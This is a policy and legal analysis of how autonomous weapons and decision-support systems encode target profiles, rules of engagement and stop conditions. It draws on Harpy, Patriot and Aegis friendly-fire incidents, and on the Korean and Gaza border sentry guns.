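# How Autonomous Weapons Encode Threat, Order and Permissible Harm

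## What an engagement objective contains

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Land mines, ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles and some drones that dive into radars all fit this definition, and none of them needs artificial intelligence. Because no person picks the individual target, people must decide beforehand what the weapon may attack, in what order, within what limits and when it must stop. These criteria make up its engagement objective. Some are software or sensor settings, another is a search area that an operator enters before launch, and some exist only as orders to the people who launch the weapon.

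Armed forces apply many of the same criteria through decision-support systems, software that finds, ranks or describes targets for people, who then decide whether to attack.

### Weapons that attack and software that advises

The usual way to distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems is by where each works in an operation. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, finding and listing targets, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. An autonomous weapon operates only in the attack phase, while decision support can serve several phases. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a bus as a missile launcher can strike it at once, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software leads to a strike only if a person acts on it.

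The dispute is over that last safeguard. Blanchard and Bruun concede that the distinction can blur in use, because a person who trusts the software too much may become a "passive approver" of whatever it recommends. Bode and Watts (2023) raise a similar worry about weapons in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, which catalogues 24 loitering munitions, expendable uncrewed aircraft that circle over an area and then dive into a target. Manufacturers advertise most such weapons as needing a human operator's authorisation for each strike, but Bode and Watts argue that the operator's control may be more nominal than meaningful. The distinction is still worth keeping, because a person who can refuse a strike can bring in facts that no sensor has recorded, provided they have enough time and information.

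Analysts also disagree about how much freedom a machine needs before it counts as autonomous. An analysis from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) points out that Harpy, an Israeli radar-hunting drone, automates every stage of its mission but cannot learn or change the mission's rules. On that view, Harpy is automated rather than autonomous. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-profit that shares its name with the treaty article on legal review of new weapons, does not make this distinction in *Target profiles* (2019). He groups the weapons by a sequence they share, in which sensors take in data, a machine analyses the data, and force follows at a time and place that no person specified. Harpy counts as an autonomous weapon in this report because who wrote a rule matters at least as much when the rule is fixed as when it is learned.

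### How Harpy works

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) builds Harpy to destroy the radars that guide air defences. IAI calls it "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in its brochure *HARPY* (2025), and says on its product page that forces can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the drone flies to a predetermined area by satellite navigation or along a programmed route, then switches on a seeker that detects radar emissions. It may apply stored rules to choose between several emitters, and if it finds none of the preferred ones, it moves on to secondary targets. Once it has selected a target, it dives at it. The newer version, Harpy NG, can circle for nine hours.

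Bode and Watts caution that it is unclear whether any force has used Harpy in its autonomous mode, so the example can show how the criteria fit together in the design but not how they have performed in war.

### When force is allowed at all

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, allows a soldier to attack enemy combatants because of their status, so an enemy soldier who is asleep or driving a supply truck is still a lawful target. Combatants who surrender, or who are left defenceless by wounds or sickness, are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) and regain protection. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

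In law enforcement, human rights law permits lethal force only against an individual who poses an imminent threat to life, and only when lesser means will not do. Membership of a group is not a justification. In a war, the owner of a gun that fires at any human shape inside a fenced zone could at least try to defend it by arguing that only enemy soldiers could be there. A police force could not defend the same gun, because a human shape is no evidence of a threat. Moyes therefore warns that human rights law may not allow the leeway in some of his proposed rules for armed conflict. Classifying a situation as war or peace thus changes what the same machine may lawfully do. The legal test for an armed conflict depends on the facts of the fighting, which limits governments' freedom to choose the classification, but the operator works under the government's classification at the time.

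Within that classification, defence ministries and senior commanders issue rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when its members may use force. These rules are often narrower than the law, and legislatures may narrow them further through the mandate they give a mission. They commonly permit self-defence against hostile intent, meaning a judged threat of imminent attack. Judging intent requires predicting what somebody will do next, and a sensor can detect only outward signs of that, such as speed or heading.

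Harpy's seeker contains none of this. A radar emits the same signal the day before a war begins as the day after, so the people who launch Harpy have to decide whether force is allowed at all.

### What the target profile captures

A target profile is the pattern of sensor data that causes a system to apply force. Moyes contrasts this with artillery, where a commander chooses a place and a time. A weapon with a target profile applies force to a kind of thing, wherever and whenever its sensors register a match. His simplest case is the anti-personnel mine, whose profile may be just "weight greater than 10kg". The designer intended it for enemy soldiers, but farmers and cattle match it too. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150kg has a narrower profile and fewer unintended matches. Moyes argues that a profile only approximates what its designers intended, and that a commander has to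 know everything that will match it, including unintended targets.

The legal standard of distinction permits attacks only on combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage at the time. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in October 2025, concludes from this definition that military radars, tanks and warships will probably remain military objectives between a weapon's launch and its strike, because they are military by nature. A civilian truck that carries troops is a target only while it carries them.

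Harpy is one of the easiest cases for this test. Its profile matches a radar that is transmitting a signal the weapon has been set to attack. The crew has an obvious defence, because the profile no longer matches once they switch the radar off. The profile might also match a civilian emitter, such as an airport's radar, if the stored signatures are too broad. IAI's brochure advertises "wide RF [radio-frequency] coverage" but lists no emitters.

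Several groups of people shape a target profile. Engineers choose the sensor, which limits how a target can be described. Harpy detects only radio signals, so its profiles can describe targets only by those signals. The supplier or the buyer's intelligence staff then fills in the details. According to SIPRI, operators of Norway's Naval Strike Missile turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and infrared models and store them in a target library. When engineers use machine learning, the people who labelled the training images also help define the profile, probably without thinking of it that way. Moyes adds that the features such a system learns may make no sense to people, in which case a commander cannot tell what might trigger it by mistake.

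### Protected people and objects

If a technician's family lives in a hut ten metres from the radar, Harpy's seeker can detect the radar but not the family. It also couldn't detect an ambulance at the gate or a crew standing outside with their hands up. Only the planners can exclude protected people, for example by drawing the search area to avoid a village, because they cannot make the weapon recognise one.

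Other weapons are designed to avoid certain objects. The British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile, as SIPRI described it in 2017, searches for armoured vehicles and can reportedly use high-resolution radar images to reject buses, cars and buildings. Some participants in the international talks on autonomous weapons have imagined a weapon that would also hold fire if it detected an ambulance near the target. Moyes is wary of the idea. The law presumes in cases of doubt that a person or object is civilian, but a list of recognisable protected things would shift the burden onto everyone else to show that they are civilian. Many ambulances are poorly marked, and an enemy who learns that a red cross stops a missile has a reason to misuse the symbol. Commanders might also fire in places where they would previously have held back.

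The last objection seems the strongest. An exclusion that only withholds fire cannot itself kill a civilian, but relying on it can lead to civilian deaths. Moyes himself suggests that operators should ignore such features when they estimate civilian harm. He is less concerned about limited cases, such as a ship's missile defence that pauses while an aircraft crosses its line of fire.

Adding sensors does not solve the problem either. IAI's brochure for a smaller sibling, *MINI HARPY* (2025), describes a camera and infrared seeker alongside the radar seeker, and says the weapon can strike "emitting and non-emitting targets". A camera might in principle show people beside a radar, but it also lets the weapon attack objects that emit no military signal. It is harder to tell whether an object is military from its shape than from such a signal.

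People are the hardest case. The ICRC notes that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it may produce similar sensor data. Both the ICRC and Moyes want states to prohibit target profiles that represent people. Engineers determine which of the categories protected by treaty a weapon can recognise.

### Ranking and the limit on civilian harm

If two radars are transmitting, Harpy needs a rule for choosing between them. A planner might rank a radar that guides long-range missiles above one that only monitors the sky. The commander's staff would normally set this ranking for each mission, within the options the supplier has built in. Outsiders rarely see these rankings. SIPRI found that comparable missiles probably have rules for ranking targets, but that the details are classified.

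When an attacker can choose among several military objectives that offer a similar advantage, the law requires attacking the one likely to endanger civilians least. A ranking by emitter type cannot implement this rule, because it contains no information about who lives near each radar. Planners could build the rule in by hand, but only for radars whose positions they already know.

The same gap appears with proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Applying the rule means comparing, before the attack, two things that have no common unit. Some forces put a number on expected civilian harm and require a higher authority's approval above a certain figure. Within that limit, whoever plans or orders the attack makes the judgement. Nothing in Harpy's published design measures expected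 civilian harm or military advantage.

The ICRC holds that the user must therefore make the assessment before activation, for every strike that could occur anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. It discusses a case very like Harpy, in which a force sends loitering weapons against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system. The force may weigh the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack, which raises the military advantage counted in the assessment. The expected civilian harm still depends on where each radar stands, and a mobile radar can drive from open desert into a town while the drone is circling. IAI sells Harpy for situations in which nobody knows where the radar is, which are also the situations in which civilian harm is hardest to predict. A commander can reduce this difficulty by confining the search to an area with no civilians.

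### When the weapon must stop

Precautions are the duty to do what is feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. The duty continues after launch. An attacker who learns that the target is not military, or that the strike would harm civilians excessively, must take every feasible step to call it off or pause it. Feasible means practicable given the military and humanitarian circumstances.

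Harpy's stopping conditions are crude. It can strike only once because the strike destroys it. Its search ends at the edge of the area or when its endurance runs out, and most loitering weapons that find no target self-destruct. The commander chooses the area and the hour of launch, but the engineers and the buyer decided years earlier whether anyone can call the weapon back. According to SIPRI, the original Harpy operates fully autonomously, while its successors Harop and Harpy NG also offer a supervised mode. An operator supervising a loitering weapon this way can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact.

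In the ICRC's view, a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty of precaution. If a force could feasibly reduce harm to civilians by using another weapon that allows a person to intervene, the law may require it to do so. The United States, Britain and Germany each began developing loitering weapons that could attack autonomously, but abandoned them before completion. SIPRI cites cost, technical problems and controversy over autonomous targeting, including the US Air Force's reported reluctance to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

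## Air defence: judging threat from a flight path

Harpy homes in on a radar signal, which is fairly direct evidence of what kind of object it has found. An incoming missile often emits no such signal, so air-defence systems infer what an object is mostly from how it moves. Three American systems do this. Patriot is a ground-based battery of radar, control station and launchers that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles. Aegis links the radars and weapons of US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that ships carry as a last defence against missiles.

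### From radar track to threat

Software joins repeated radar detections of an object into a track, calculates the object's speed, altitude and heading, and compares the track with stored profiles. A ballistic missile, for example, descends fast and steeply, while an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions much as Harpy does, heads for the radar tracking it. The object's own emissions, such as those from a fighter's targeting radar, can add evidence. Phalanx fires at very short range and uses a simpler test. It broadly checks whether an object is approaching the ship at a missile's speed and on a course that could hit it.

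An aircraft coming in to land can match some of these patterns. Armed forces therefore also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio signal prompts the aircraft's transponder to reply with a code. Patriot's software treats the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). This is weak evidence, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either. Moyes's objection to lists of recognisable protected things also applies here, since anyone who cannot send the right sign loses the benefit of the doubt.

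### Who decides to fire

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. The software is then closer to decision support, though the crew may have only a minute to disagree with it. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon system. Aegis crews can likewise order each launch themselves or set rules under which the ship fires automatically.

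One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American missile defence system of the 1970s built for nuclear war. Safeguard was meant to operate at the edge of space, where there were few friendly objects to mistake for threats. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode at all.

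The 1991 Gulf War changed that, because engagements with ballistic missiles left too little time for step-by-step human control. The results were mixed from the first week. In *False Alarms and False Targets*, the U.S. Department of Defense counted 20 occasions when Patriots detected nonexistent missiles. The batteries fired 22 or 24 interceptors at these false targets, depending on the report. The radar had picked up stray signals from American aircraft, jamming pods and airport radars through its unshielded back, and soldiers had no part in the decisions to fire. Units then switched to manual engagement, while engineers changed the software and fitted makeshift shrouds. The department found no false engagements after 23 January. Hawley writes that the Army still left the war with unwarranted trust in the automatic mode, and that his warnings in 1992 had no effect.

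### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, Greenwich time, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both of the aircraft's crew. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and the aircraft did not respond to their IFF interrogation. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

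The RAF's Board of Inquiry found that the crew had complied with their rules of engagement. The problem was partly the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which covered the many such missiles available worldwide and also fitted the Tornado's descent. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified.

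Several other protections failed that night. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system.

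The Ministry of Defence summary does not name the people who set the criteria. A worldwide list suits a weapon that an army might send anywhere, so engineers and Army specialists probably settled it long before this war. The American-led command set the rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British explanation is more complete, because a broken transponder leads to a shootdown only if an aircraft can also meet the other criteria for a missile.

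### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The next day an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery south of Najaf after the battery's radar locked on to the jet. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot may have taken the radar for an Iraqi one. The human pilot misidentified the Patriot by applying a rule much like its own, that an object behaving as if it is about to attack is an enemy.

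On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two accounts differ on who decided to fire. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's account, in which a battery mistook the jet for a missile and alerted a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also reported a missile. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

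Hawley's version has no such order. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had left batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before any shot. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false missile track. To prepare for an engagement, the officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a missile and found the F/A-18.

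Hawley's account explains more than Central Command's summary, which gave no reason why operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. He also led the Army's later study of how its crews worked with Patriot's automation, though he was writing 14 years after the event. In either version, the second report added less than the operators believed, because two batteries with the same software and similar radars can make the same mistake for the same reason.

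### Why most alarms can be false

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and found that the "operating protocol was largely automatic" and poorly suited to the conditions. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which the board rounded to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

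This ratio limits how far a crew can trust an alarm. Suppose the system detects every real missile, and let *f* be the chance that it wrongly labels a friendly sortie as a threat. Then:

share of alarms that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 41,000 × *f*)

The board's public summary gives no measured value for *f*, so the rates below are purely illustrative.

| Assumed false-alarm rate per friendly sortie | Friendly sorties labelled as threats | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are real |
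|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 on average | 9 | 96% |

If a system classified 99.9% of friendly flights correctly, about four out of five of its alarms would still be false. Real missiles would account for most alarms only if the system misclassified fewer than about 1 in 4,600 friendly flights. An operator told that the system is 99.9% accurate might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that an alarm is almost certainly genuine.

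The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, although the safety record looks excellent when measured by sorties, at one shootdown in every 20,500. There must have been more than two false alarms, because crews did not fire on every one. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, recalled in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that its display showed missiles that did not exist and labelled American aircraft as ballistic missiles.

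Counting by sortie is a simplification, because some flights never came near a Patriot while others crossed the view of several. The Defense Science Board estimated that the coalition's 60 or so batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, an error rate of only 1 in 100,000 would produce 20 false threats. Alarms for anti-radiation missiles may have been even more likely to be false, since the board's summary mentions no Iraqi attack with one. If there was none, every alarm of that type was false.

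Tighter criteria reduce false alarms but can cause the system to miss a real missile. The RAF board's proposal avoids much of this trade-off, because removing weapons that Iraq did not own from the list of threats does not make its actual weapons harder to recognise. But the proposal depends on good intelligence. If Iraq had secretly bought a new missile, a system using the narrower list might have missed it.

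### What changed after 2003

The rules of engagement changed first. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested. It was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

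The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended changes within Britain's control: an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The published summary contains no recommendation to narrow the missile criteria. Although the board had criticised American software, the closest it came to recommending such a change was to ask British liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did.

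In the United States, the Defense Science Board called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the encrypted IFF mode, which was known from years of exercises to perform poorly. Hawley reports that the Army added oversight to its firing decisions and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software. Neither Hawley nor the board's public summary mentions any narrowing of the criteria that the Tornado had met, although the board's full report is classified.

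More operator control may help less than the board hoped, because people are bad at monitoring a system that is nearly always right. General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley concludes that when a crew lacks the training to question an automated system, the system is fully automatic in practice. More time and independent information would probably help such a crew more than another manual control.

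### Aegis and the human reading

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner was climbing inside a civilian air corridor, and the ship's sensors tracked it correctly. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that the crew misread the Aegis data and concluded that the aircraft was descending towards them at a fighter's speed. Their captain ordered two missiles fired, so requiring a human decision would not have saved the passengers. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon afterwards announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays.

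A more recent Aegis case combined faulty equipment with human error. In December 2024, during a night of drone and missile attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reported that the Navy's investigation, published a year later, found the incident entirely avoidable.

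Many of the causes were the same as in 2003. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The data link that shares aircraft positions was also unreliable. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was defending. Investigators held the captain responsible and called his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". But the Navy also found that the IFF software problem affected other ships, and it has since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

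### Drones in the same sky

Drones make classification harder because many fly low and slowly, like helicopters and light aircraft, and because friendly forces fly them too. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired on an American Reaper drone but did not bring it down, as TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* noted.

Mass drone attacks also change the proportion of aircraft that are hostile. For a few minutes, hostile drones may outnumber friendly aircraft, which makes automatic fire much more likely to hit an enemy. An hour later, when the defenders' own jets return, most of the aircraft exposed to the same settings would be friendly. An automated counter-drone weapon therefore needs a rule for leaving automatic mode as well as criteria for targets, and the ten-day legal review for counter-drone weapons leaves little time to test either.

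The findings from the *Gettysburg* are only indirect evidence about such weapons, because the ship's captain decided to fire. The same caution applies to Kuwait, whose air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 during Iranian missile and drone attacks. All six crew members survived. Ryan reported in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* that Central Command was still investigating the cause, so it was not yet known whether automated classification had played a part.

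### Are defensive systems uncontroversial?

Supporters of autonomy in weapons often cite air defence as the easy case, since it protects people, fires at objects and must act faster than a crew can. The record from Iraq partly supports this view. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Even Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, because a crew that checked every track could be overwhelmed.

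The claim about objects is weaker, because the aircraft that matched Patriot's missile profiles had people inside. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines three cases in which airliners were shot down: Iran Air 655, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Iran in 2020.

A defensive purpose can make it easier to fire at the wrong target. Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 had no general air-defence role, but they were allowed to engage ballistic missiles and to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The Tornado became a permitted target only because software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, so the rules treated its approach as an attack on the battery. Automatic fire is therefore easiest to justify for a gun like Phalanx on an empty stretch of sea, and hardest to justify for a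 battery beside an airbase or under an airline route.

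## Border guard guns: crossing a line as grounds for force

Supporters of automated border guns argue that a closed zone on land can be as free of civilians as the open sea around Phalanx, so the gun only has to detect a person. South Korea has tested such a gun on the edge of the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip that has separated it from North Korea since the 1953 armistice. Israel has mounted guns on towers along its boundary with Gaza.

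In both cases, the best evidence is that an operator decides whether to fire. Each is therefore a remotely operated gun with a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon system.

### The Korean sentry

Samsung Techwin, then the Samsung group's defence company, led development of the SGR-A1. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes a fixed post with low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors and pattern-recognition software. It can spot a person two miles away by day and one mile away at night, and its machine gun has a range of 800 metres. Somebody walking straight towards the gun across open ground would therefore be in view for nearly half an hour before coming within range in daylight, and for about ten minutes at night. Even ten minutes is far longer than a Patriot crew gets.

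According to Military Periscope, a weapons database, South Korea's sentry gun presumes that anyone entering the DMZ is an enemy, then tries to identify them by voice and an access code. It also alerts a command centre. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *South Korea Deploys Killer Robot In DMZ* says that an operator who cannot identify an intruder over the audio or video link can order the gun post to fire its machine gun or grenade launcher. Counting a failed identification against the person reverses the legal presumption of civilian status.

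South Korea's Commerce Ministry said at the unveiling that the robot could also respond more mildly, by sounding an alarm or firing rubber bullets, as The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border* reported. Samsung also offered an acoustic device that makes intruders nauseous, according to sales literature quoted in IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest*.

Velez-Green writes that the SGR-A1 can recognise surrender, for example when a person drops a weapon and raises their hands. Human Rights Watch (2012) published a photograph of a test in which a man played a surrendering enemy soldier. Neither source gives an error rate, and a staged test is poor evidence of how the system would respond to a frightened person at night. An unarmed defector would have no weapon to drop, and a wounded soldier may be unable to raise his arms or hear the warning. The wounded soldier is *hors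 de combat*, and the law protects him even if he makes no gesture of surrender.

It is unclear how widely South Korea has used the gun. StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008) claimed that the country halted plans for armed robots on the DMZ after a year-long trial because the sensors failed to detect refugees and North Korean troops. Velez-Green dates the first reported test of the SGR-A1 in the DMZ to 2010 and says several units were reportedly operational by 2015. According to SecurityInformed, Samsung reported a successful deployment there. These accounts may describe different stages of the project, but they don't show how often the sensors miss or misclassify people.

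### The towers around Gaza

Israel's system is called Sentry-Tech, or *Roeh-Yoreh* ("Sees-Fires") in Hebrew. Its maker, the arms company Rafael, put 7.62 mm machine guns on towers along the Gaza border fence, and observers in a command centre activate them, according to Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns*. The system was meant to protect soldiers. StrategyPage's *Iron Man Is Jewish* (2008) says that Palestinian fighters had often attacked the patrols guarding the fence and had kidnapped one soldier.

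Early reports made the system sound more automatic than it was. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) first described sensors that would shoot anything entering a 60-kilometre stretch of the border, then explained that a remote operator would authorise the fire.

The army's orders created the zone. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017), a legal study for the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, collects reports that Israel had linked guns, ground sensors and drones to create "automated kill zones" 1,500 metres deep. B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights group, said the army had declared large areas near the fence off limits and allegedly let soldiers fire at anyone who entered. On the Gaza side, the boundary was not clearly marked or fenced, and the dangerous areas contained about 35% of Gaza's farmland. All these reports predate the war that began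 in October 2023.

### Could either gun fire without an operator?

The evidence conflicts on whether the SGR-A1 could fire on its own. Myung Ho Yoo, who led Samsung's team, said in 2007 that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot." Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot could decide. He also cites a report for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news outlets, all describing an autonomous function. Samsung denied that the robot had one. The company told *Popular Science* in 2007 that a person had to turn a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire".

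Velez-Green concedes that the matter is unsettled, but adds that Samsung and South Korea could not admit to such a function even if it existed, because of the bad publicity. That is a reason to give the denial less weight, but it isn't evidence that the function exists. The number of reports isn't strong evidence either, since some may repeat others.

A second South Korean gun shows more clearly how little may separate the two kinds of system. DoDaam builds the Super aEgis II, which Brehm says South Korea has also deployed in the DMZ. The original version could fire automatically. Customers were uneasy, so DoDaam required an operator to unlock the gun first, though its engineers called this requirement temporary. The change gave a person control over firing but left the criteria for targeting people the same.

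The evidence of human control is stronger for the Israeli system, Sentry-Tech. When its sensors found a target, an operator had to check it through the gun's own camera before pulling the trigger. One source told a reporter that the eventual aim was a "closed loop" with no human intervention. Brehm concluded in 2017 that no sentry system then in use was selecting and attacking targets without direct human intervention.

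### The zone as a target profile

Yoo, quoted by Brehm, explained the rule behind the SGR-A1: "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy." Velez-Green reports that Samsung's engineers accordingly programmed the system to identify any human in the DMZ as an enemy. A person's location thus replaces a judgement about hostile intent.

The target profile combines a human shape, defined by engineers, with a boundary set by the military. The Super aEgis II, for example, lets an operator set the perimeter that it scans. An officer who moves the boundary by 200 metres makes everyone in that strip a potential target. This requires no change to the software and probably no new legal review of the weapon.

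Defectors match this profile. Velez-Green argued in March 2015 that the DMZ was so heavily fortified that anyone who got within range could reasonably be presumed to be a combatant, since most refugees leave North Korea through China. Three months later a North Korean soldier defected by walking across it. He was a combatant, but shooting him would still have been wrong if he was trying to surrender. Brehm also notes that a South Korean civilian crossed in the other direction in 2009. Such crossings are rare, but attacks are too, so in a quiet year most of the gun's alarms could be false, as Patriot's could.

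In Gaza, farmers are the most obvious example of people who might enter the border zone without posing a threat. After a 2010 incident involving Sentry-Tech, it was unclear whether the casualties were farmers or gunmen. The control centres reportedly record all footage from the towers' cameras, but the army had refused to say how many Palestinians the system had killed. If the army let an outside body examine the recordings, they could show how often harmless people had been treated as threats for entering the zone.

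In a 2019 paper for Article 36, Brehm objects that people inside a danger zone may have to show that they are not targets. Moyes raises the same objection to lists of recognisable protected objects, but it is more serious here because the danger zone covers people and no list of exceptions protects them.

### Why human rights law asks about the individual

Brehm argues that outside hostilities, a state must "individuate" force, which means justifying its use against a particular person at a particular moment. A target profile that represents a category fails this test, however accurately a machine applies it.

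Her main precedent is the border between East and West Germany. East Germany fitted its fence with fragmentation mines triggered by trip-wires, and ordered its guards to "annihilate" people who crossed. The former head of its border troops later told the UN Human Rights Committee that the mines lay in military exclusion zones behind high fences and warning signs, and were meant to defend against a NATO attack. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights rejected similar arguments from former East German leaders, objecting to the weapons' automatic and indiscriminate effect and to the categorical nature of the guards' orders.

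East Germany was using its border to stop its own people from leaving, and the court gave weight to that. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether a state may guard a line against armed attackers. A Turkish case is closer to that question. Turkey had mined a security zone around a post to protect its forces, fenced it, put up signs and warned the nearby village. A boy named Erkan Erol followed his sheep into the zone and lost a leg. In 2006 the court accepted the minefield's purpose but still found a violation, because the zone was on the village's grazing land and Turkey had not done enough to keep civilians out.

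Brehm infers that a state using a very broad target profile must effectively keep out everyone who matches it but whom the state may not lawfully kill. She acknowledges that the judgment is weaker as a precedent because the court relied on a treaty that did not exist at the time of the events.

The court's rulings on shootings along the ceasefire line in Cyprus bear most directly on the challenge procedure. Those killed included a guard who had crossed to greet his Turkish counterpart and a demonstrator who had climbed a flagpole. Brehm concludes from these cases that a state must assess whether lethal force is absolutely necessary even when a person ignores a warning, appears to carry a weapon or wears an enemy uniform. A gun's warning and delay before firing do not amount to that assessment.

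Brehm adds that automation removes one of the usual justifications for shooting, a guard's defence of his own life, because nobody is on the tower to be threatened. An intruder might still threaten people behind the fence, for example by carrying a bomb towards a village, but then the operator needs evidence about that intruder. She concludes that a person must be actively engaged in every use of force outside hostilities. She leaves open a narrow exception for a system that, under constant human supervision, only times the shot at a hostage-taker.

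### The case for an announced zone

The military argument starts from the scale of the threat, since the DMZ is about 250 kilometres long and Seoul is only about 56 kilometres to the south. Velez-Green argues that human sentries get tired, bored and frightened, and that operators who must approve every shot could not keep up with waves of attackers at several points. In his view, a gun that fires unless an operator stops it would hold the line longer, and North Korea, knowing this, would be less likely to attack. He would limit such guns to fixed positions, short ranges and borders where civilians do not travel, and he rules out the US-Mexico border.

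This argument is reasonable for automatic fire during an invasion, when nearly every figure in the zone would be an enemy soldier, but weak for a quiet night with one person walking south, when the operator has time to look and send a patrol. Velez-Green also admits that an operator would probably be too late to save the first people the gun wrongly attacked. He thinks the off switch would prevent a massacre, but it would probably not save someone crossing alone.

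His argument also depends on the law of war applying. The armistice stopped the fighting in Korea without a peace treaty, so a government could claim that the armed conflict never ended and that enemy soldiers remain targets because of their status. Many specialists at a 2012 ICRC meeting held that a person's status, function or conduct decides which rules apply, wherever they are. On that view, a North Korean soldier in the DMZ would be a lawful target as long as the conflict lasts.

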